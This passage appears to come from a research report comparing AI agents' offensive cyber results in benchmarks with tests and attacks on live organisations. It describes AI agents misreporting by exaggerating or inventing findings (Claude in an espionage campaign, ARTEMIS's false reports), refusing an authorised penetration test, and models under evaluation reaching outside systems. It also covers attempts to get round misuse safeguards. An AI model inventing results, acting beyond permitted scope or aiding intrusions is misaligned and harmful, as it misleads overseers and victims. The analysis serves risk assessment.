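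The military results are weaker evidence for active defence than they first appear. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker facing no defender took about 48 hours in total to take over a military range and 4 hours to take over an enterprise one. Attackers in the new study had only five and a half hours, so they might well have failed on the military network even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would not have changed the results, because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans. Repeating the test on the same network, with the same time limit but no defender, would show how much the defender contributed.

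The earlier study did make such a comparison, and found that AI defenders reduced the attackers' success by between 0% and 55%, depending on the range, so attackers kept at least 45% of their original success rate. But an AI defender with half an hour to prepare differs from an experienced SOC team, which knows its network and can ask colleagues whether an unusual login was theirs. The head start also combines hardening with monitoring, so we can't tell from the results how much each one helped.

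The decoys on CVE-Bench and the honeypots in the Fudan networks suggest that agents are easy to notice when somebody has set traps for intruders. But a typical company has to distinguish the agent's activity from the ordinary work of its staff, which the government organisation in CISA's exercise failed to do.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests of attacking ability include active defenders. In RAND's experiments, one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target. This can't happen in a fresh container, but an intrusion that a company hasn't fully cleaned up may make the next one easier.

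Researchers could learn much about detection without adding a defender if they kept the records a defender would have seen. The consultancy Booz Allen's *the offensive frontier ai as the attacker* describes an index that scores models on a working Active Directory network. The index uses network traffic, machine logs and intrusion detection to check how far a model got, so the score doesn't depend on the model's own account. The same records could show when the first serious alert appeared. An alert ten minutes into a 15-hour run would have given even a slow team time to respond, whereas one in the last ten minutes would have been little help.

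### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI rates the danger of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the highest level for cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

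On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below. By 1 September, it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold.

The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes the perfect score on ExploitBench and the lower score on 20 more recent flaws in V8. While working on those 20, the model also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit. The evidence closest to the threshold's wording comes from expert-led tests on a "hardened" browser and a "hardened" operating system. In the browser, the model combined flaws so that opening a web page was enough for the exploit to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. In the operating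 system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These are serious results, but they cover one browser and one operating system, and the condition refers to many critical systems. Irregular's findings on the database and the phone add variety, though the phone flaw had limited effects. The condition also excludes human intervention, so it would allow experts to choose a target and check the result, but not to suggest which part of the program to examine. OpenAI doesn't describe how the experts divided the work with the model.

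Zero Energy provides better evidence for the condition about complete attacks. AISI believes its results support the Critical rating because the models devised a new attack on a hardened network and carried it out given only a high-level goal. The router error weakens the claim that they did so from start to finish, since they didn't have to break in from outside. The planned runs from outside the network would test whether they can break in.

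The Critical rating is partly a decision about precautions. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a model at this level, both during development and after release, so waiting for proof that it can break into many systems would defeat the purpose. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore be rated Critical even if attacks by people using the public version rarely succeed.

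### What counts as a hardened target

Irregular tested the same model and concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict OpenAI and AISI because the three organisations use the word "hardened" for different things.

| Organisation | Hardened target | Result | Known limits of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A browser and an operating system, both unnamed | Full compromise of each | Experts led the work, and OpenAI doesn't list the protections |
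| AISI | A simulated company network that follows many recommended practices | Administrative control in every completed run | No SOC, Credential Guard off, unintended internal access |
| Irregular | "Fully hardened" targets, which it doesn't define | No success | The set of targets is unclear |

Irregular may mean products with every standard protection switched on. Its browser example fits this reading, because the model succeeded with the content sandbox disabled and Irregular stresses that a complete attack would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI reports such an escape, so if this reading is right, the two organisations got different results from similar targets.

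Differences in effort could explain that. In OpenAI's complete-browser test, GPT-6 Astra took 41 hours in total to break into the official release. FrontierCyber, an automated suite of 226 challenges, may not allow that long for each one, and it has no expert in charge. So the model might be able to break into a fully protected browser and still fail to do so in FrontierCyber.

Irregular may instead mean its Elite challenges, none of which the model solved, or targets with several layers of defence that include monitoring, in which case there is no conflict. Escaping a browser's sandbox shows that the model can overcome that product's protections, but not that it can also get past a company's filters, steal data and avoid the staff who are watching. AISI's network had several layers, but nobody was monitoring it, and GPT-6 Astra improved least on Irregular's evasion tasks.

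The results suggest that GPT-6 Astra can defeat the standard protections on some products, given enough time, and can take over at least one well-designed network from the inside. They don't show how often it could do either against a defended organisation. Hardening a system with better settings and fewer exposed features still makes an attack slower and more expensive, but at a median of $168 for a whole network, cost alone will not deter many attackers. The extra time helps the owner mainly if somebody is watching for intruders.

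## Tests and attacks on live organisations

AI agents have broken into real organisations, often through default passwords, stolen logins and insecure settings rather than the catalogued software flaws in most test containers. Container tests leave out these routes, so they can understate how often an agent would get into a real target by any route. But few reports give the number of targets the agents tried, so the reported break-ins don't show how often agents succeed.

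### A live university network

The fullest record of a live test is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which researchers at Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI released in December 2025. They had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks contained about 8,000 machines, mostly running Unix-based systems. The university scanned its machines for known flaws every month, set deadlines for fixing them and required firewalls on individual machines. It also required intrusion detection and central logging for moderate-risk and high-risk systems.

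Each participant received an account with a student's permissions. The professionals earned a flat $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers built an agent program, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents and a separate module checks each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other switched between five supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. All these models are far behind current ones.

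The rules banned destructive actions, disruption of services and attempts to deceive staff. A researcher watched every agent session and could end it by stopping the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. A member of the university's IT department monitored the network for problems. No agent left the permitted area.

| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Score | Rank of 15 |
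|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while surveying the network. ARTEMIS ran on the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA without refusing, so those two agents' results are poor measures of the models' abilities.

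The score includes points for technical difficulty as well as severity, whereas an attacker would usually prefer the easiest way in. The mixed-model ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone, so its high rank doesn't depend on the points for difficulty. With 8,000 machines to choose from, all ten professionals and both versions of ARTEMIS found at least one critical vulnerability, so finding one was evidently not hard.

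The agents made more false reports than the professionals. Of ARTEMIS's 22 reports across both versions, 15 were valid, six were wrong and one was a duplicate. The professionals submitted 71, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. ARTEMIS once reported that a default password had worked when the site had only redirected it to the login page. Security teams waste time checking false reports, but an attacker can often identify one quickly by trying to use the supposed access.

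ARTEMIS with GPT-5, which came seventh, cost $291 for its 16 hours, or about $18 an hour. The mixed-model version, which came second, cost $944, or $59 an hour, almost the same as the researchers' figure of $60 an hour for a professional. Over ten hours, running costs were about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version and $66 for the mixed-model version, compared with about $290 in fees for the professionals. The agents' figures leave out the pay of the people who supervised them and checked their reports.

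### Where agents and people did better

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a remote-access device with a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which worked from a command line and struggled with graphical pages, reported some minor configuration errors in the same device and moved on.

Using the command line helped ARTEMIS with an old server-management page that modern browsers could not load. The professionals gave up on the page, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents in parallel. One professional noticed an exposed staff directory server but never returned to it, while ARTEMIS exploited such a server as soon as it found one.

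The researchers then tested whether hints would help ARTEMIS find four vulnerabilities that people had found but it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version five levels of hints, from detailed clues to just the machine's name, and up to two hours per attempt. It found three of the vulnerabilities with the most detailed hints and the fourth with less detailed ones. With only general information or the machine's name, it succeeded in one of eight attempts.

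The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS mainly had trouble recognising vulnerabilities, not exploiting them. This agrees with the experiments on web applications, in which agents did much better once they knew where to look. However, the researchers made only one attempt per combination, and the results are not entirely consistent. The table shows that ARTEMIS found the remote-access flaw with medium hints and with only the machine's name, but according to the text it needed medium or high hints.

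### What the defenders knew

The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore gives no estimate of *u*, the chance that an agent finishes before somebody stops it. It may also overstate *r*, the chance that requests reach the vulnerable code, if a filter would otherwise have stopped some of the approved actions.

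The paper doesn't report how many actions the staff approved or how early the first one came. Those two numbers would have shown whether the university was likely to catch ARTEMIS.

Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. Participants couldn't deceive staff, which CISA's red team had done. They also had only ten hours, while a commercial test usually lasts one to two weeks. The professionals and the agents worked under the same conditions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any estimate of how either would do against an alert university.

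### Do CVE benchmarks leave out too much?

The researchers argue that benchmarks based on CVEs "lack the scope, noise, and interactivity of live systems". Their data best support the point about scope. Judging by the titles of ARTEMIS's 15 valid reports, 13 concerned default passwords, missing logins or loose settings. The other two, on outdated remote-login software and on name servers, resemble the flaws in a CVE benchmark. CVE-Bench bans password guessing, so it would have given ARTEMIS no credit for some of its most serious findings. In terms of the earlier model, the study mostly measured *a*, the chance that some other route works, and provides little evidence about *e*, the chance that an exploit for a known flaw works.

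Even so, known flaws were common on the network. One professional reported nine cases of outdated software, four of them critical. The scoring formula deducts points for flaws that a participant confirmed but did not exploit, and this person's score is possible only if they exploited at most one of the nine. A CVE benchmark tests exploitation, which this professional mostly skipped but a criminal might not.

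The researchers also ran ARTEMIS on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks behind SaferAI's risk estimates. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the exercises and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 with the same model and CyAgent scored 19.4. The Cybench results therefore didn't predict the large difference between the two agent programs on the live network. Part of the reason is that CyAgent stopped after less than two hours while ARTEMIS kept working, and persistence is no advantage in short exercises.

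This is good evidence that isolated puzzles miss something important, but Cybench doesn't use CVEs, and the researchers didn't run ARTEMIS on a CVE benchmark. Each agent also ran only once, on one network. The remote-access device and the old management page show that interactivity matters, though it helped the agent in one case and hurt it in the other. ARTEMIS's six wrong reports suggest that a live network contains many misleading signs, but this evidence is weaker because there was no quiet network for comparison.

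The paper also notes that leading models scored around 50% or lower on several benchmarks while criminals were already using AI successfully, and infers that the benchmarks leave out significant complexities. If those complexities only made attacks harder, real attackers would do worse than the benchmarks suggest. So either some of the complexities make attacks easier, or criminals succeed by trying many targets. ARTEMIS's findings fit the first explanation, and misuse reports contain examples of both.

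### AISI searches its own cloud

The ARTEMIS study used a working network whose defenders had been asked to let the agents through. AISI left its defences running during a two-week search for configuration errors in its own research platform. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the target was a staging copy, a separate installation used for testing changes. It contained no real data but had the same detection systems as the live platform, and the weaknesses found in the copy also applied to the live platform.

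AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine. Its staff used several AI models in three ways:

- A coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws.
- An autonomous agent explored the running system and tried to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see.
- A security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

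Reading the source code produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but many were less serious than the model had rated them, and some couldn't be exploited. Other parts of the system already blocked some of the attacks, and a few of the supposed errors were deliberate choices. This method was the easiest to start but took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to check the reports.

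The other two methods both found a serious error that nobody had noticed. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found this route for less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in model use. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the error.

Of the two detection systems, the basic commercial alerting product didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. The more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other accounts' access. AISI doesn't say whether those alerts came before the agent reached the data, or whether the staff on duty would have acted on them.

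An outsider would first have to take over a researcher's machine or account, so the result applies to what happens after a successful phishing email, as do AISI's tests on the simulated network Zero Energy. But AISI's platform is a real system with real configuration errors, so an agent can find a long route through a network outside simulations too.

### Scanning government code

The British government ran a larger search in 2026, described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published that June. In weekly sessions over a month, staff from nine government organisations used AI models to scan public source code. They reported 407 findings for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 each. The critical ones included weaknesses that could let an attacker bypass a login, obtain data or run code on a server. A weakness in one repository behind an important digital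 service could have let an outsider run code on the machine that automates changes to the software.

The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some were already known and blocked by other protections. The case study doesn't report how many, so 407 can't be taken as the number of ways into government systems. In one case, an AI agent lowered the rating of a finding after discovering a backup mechanism.

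According to the case study, a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily be good at finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. The study doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't compare the models' benchmark scores with their results on government code. It reports that many leading and near-leading models performed similarly when the teams organised the work well, and that human expertise was still important to the best findings.

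Anyone can read this code, so an attacker could run much the same scan for a similar price. The attacker would have a list of possible flaws but no colleagues to say which ones the live services already blocked. A flaw in the code means an attack may be possible, but the configuration of the deployed copy (*c*) and the filters in front of it (*r*) determine whether it would work.

### Bug bounties on production sites

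Bug-bounty programmes put testers closer to an outsider's position. Companies invite people to look for flaws in their live services and report them, often for a reward. The security company XBOW entered its automated tester in programmes on HackerOne, whose largest leaderboard ranks researchers by the value of their reports. XBOW reached first place in the United States by June 2025. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that it later reached first place worldwide.

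XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* states that the company's automated tester worked without inside knowledge and submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Staff reviewed each report first, as HackerOne's rules for automated tools required.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the company | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
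| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

By XBOW's own figures, the programmes' owners had resolved or accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports with an outcome, or 72% if duplicates count as real flaws that somebody else reported first. This contradicts XBOW's statement that the owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Even so, either figure shows that the tester could find flaws in deployed services with their real settings and filters.

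HackerOne's numbers support the lower figure. In *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, Williams reports more than 1,100 submissions from autonomous agents, nearly half of them valid, and HackerOne (2025) counts more than 560 valid reports. Most of these submissions may have come from XBOW, so the figures confirm its account but don't show that other agents do equally well.

By comparison, HackerOne said in April 2026 that about 25% of findings across the platform were confirmed as exploitable. This doesn't show that agents are twice as accurate as people, because XBOW's staff had already filtered its reports, and a valid report isn't necessarily a confirmed exploitable flaw. The agents' contribution was also small. HackerOne (2026) bases its latest annual report on 92,194 valid reports, more than 160 times the number from agents in the previous edition.

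Williams adds that 78% of the agents' valid findings were cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. Such a flaw can be serious, but it usually doesn't give the attacker control of the server, and often works only if a visitor opens a particular page. A valid report therefore requires much less than most of the goals in CVE-Bench. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, the company's co-founder Michiel Prins says that agents do well on flaws with predictable behaviour, while individual people still find most of the high-impact ones. That was in 2025, and current models are much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

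XBOW reported some serious flaws. In the 90 days before its post, programme owners rated 54 of its findings critical and 242 high, about a third of those they rated. One was a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software from Palo Alto Networks that affected more than 2,000 machines.

The results could overstate or understate how well XBOW would do on an average website. Companies with bounty programmes have usually had many people look for flaws already, as the 208 duplicates suggest, so the easy ones may be gone. But XBOW could choose among hundreds of thousands of targets. It scored them on features such as the presence of a web application firewall, a login form and the number of reachable pages, then concentrated on the most promising. The company doesn't say how many sites it tested or how often it found nothing. Owners accepted 49% of the reports, but the share of sites where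 the agent could find a flaw might be far lower.

### Criminals and spies

Security companies and AI developers also publish accounts of real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the group breached about 10% to 20% of its targets.

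Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen logins and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including logins that didn't work, so people had to check its claims. ARTEMIS's false reports are a milder version of the same problem.

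Anthropic banned the accounts it identified over the following ten days, which may have ended some intrusions before they succeeded. Such intervention can reduce *u* even when the victim has noticed nothing. Tests such as ExploitGym exclude it because the developers switch off their misuse filters. It also doesn't affect attackers who run a downloadable model on their own machines.

A less skilled attacker had more victims in early 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Firewalls are an obstacle that test containers lack, but this attacker found management pages that owners had left open to the internet and logged in with weak passwords. Amazon's investigators saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls.

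The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks, and a person then ran them. The campaign is therefore weaker evidence about autonomous agents than Anthropic's case, but it is unusually good evidence about failure because the attacker left working notes on a publicly accessible server. The notes record repeated failed attempts to exploit known software flaws. Some targets had installed the fix, others had closed the network port the attack needed, and some flaws didn't apply to the target's operating system.

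A container removes those obstacles. A closed port reduces *r*, and a flaw that doesn't apply to the installed system reduces *c*. AWS reports that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, and moved on to easier targets when it met better defences. A container test with the same software flaws would have overstated this attacker's chances of using them. A test without weak passwords would also have missed the method that worked more than 600 times. A stronger agent might have done better against the defended targets, since this attacker couldn't repair exploits that failed.

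### Newer misuse cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the company found no cyberattacks using the more capable Fable or Mythos models. The report gives partial counts for several groups.

| Group | Organisations targeted | Breaches described | What people did |
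|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | At least 8 lost email records | Adjusted the automated workflows |
| Chinese-speaking group | About 50 | At least 3 | Built tools and joined in during intrusions |
| Criminals attacking AI companies | About 30 in four days | Not stated for the 30 | Set the scope for each target |

Dividing the third column by the second gives unreliable percentages, about 40% for the Russian group and 6% for the Chinese-speaking one. Anthropic doesn't say that the breaches it describes are the only ones. Its count for the Russian group includes organisations that appeared in plans and early research as well as those under attack. The report also says this group scanned services at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, so its percentage depends on whether a scan counts as targeting.

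Most intrusions by suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal collective also started with stolen logins. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, breaching one software supplier gave them data from about 200 of its customers. A single-service target has no suppliers or customers, so it can't represent a break-in through a supplier or the damage to a supplier's customers.

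The criminals who attacked AI companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. They tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. This is one of the few published cases in which attackers had a clear goal and clearly failed to reach it. But the same group had already obtained working keys to AI services from one company, so whether the campaign succeeded depends on which goal an analyst counts.

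Some intrusions happened during testing, with no attacker involved. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models under evaluation that year reached real systems belonging to outside organisations.

### The missing denominator

To estimate how often agents succeed against deployed services, researchers need to know how many targets were tried, but published cases usually give only the number breached. A report of 20 breached companies could describe a criminal who tried 40 and succeeded 50% of the time, or one who tried 20,000 and succeeded 0.1% of the time.

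Successful attacks are also more likely to become public. Suppose that criminals run 1,000 campaigns with agents and 50 of them breach at least one target. If investigators publish half of the successful campaigns and 2% of the failures, the public sees 25 successes and 19 failures. About 57% of the published campaigns succeeded, compared with 5% of all campaigns. These numbers are invented, but a smaller difference in publication rates would also cause a large error when most campaigns fail.

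Anthropic warns that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable and new. Its larger dataset of real attacks, which *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts by technique, is also selective. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*, the 832 cases include only those banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. An attacker who gave up after a few failed requests would leave less detail than one who spent a week inside a company, and so would be less likely to be included.

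Some successes are also missing from the published cases. Nobody can report an intrusion that goes unnoticed, and Anthropic can see only what attackers do with its own models. A group using a downloadable model may succeed more often, because no provider can ban the group, and may leave much less evidence. The published cases therefore don't provide even a reliable upper limit on the success rate.

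The authorised tests have less of this problem. The ARTEMIS researchers published failures too, including the agents' wrong reports and the fact that three agents found nothing. But the test covered only one organisation, which had agreed to take part, and the 8,000 machines on its network share the same administrators and policies. AISI's search also covered one organisation, and the nine organisations in the government study had volunteered their code.

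XBOW could more easily supply the missing number, because it keeps a database of the domains it considers. If it published how many sites its agent tested, how long the agent spent on each and which sites had a web application firewall, others could calculate how often the agent found a serious flaw and how much firewalls affected that rate. The result would apply only to companies that invite testers, but it would cover thousands of deployed services instead of one.
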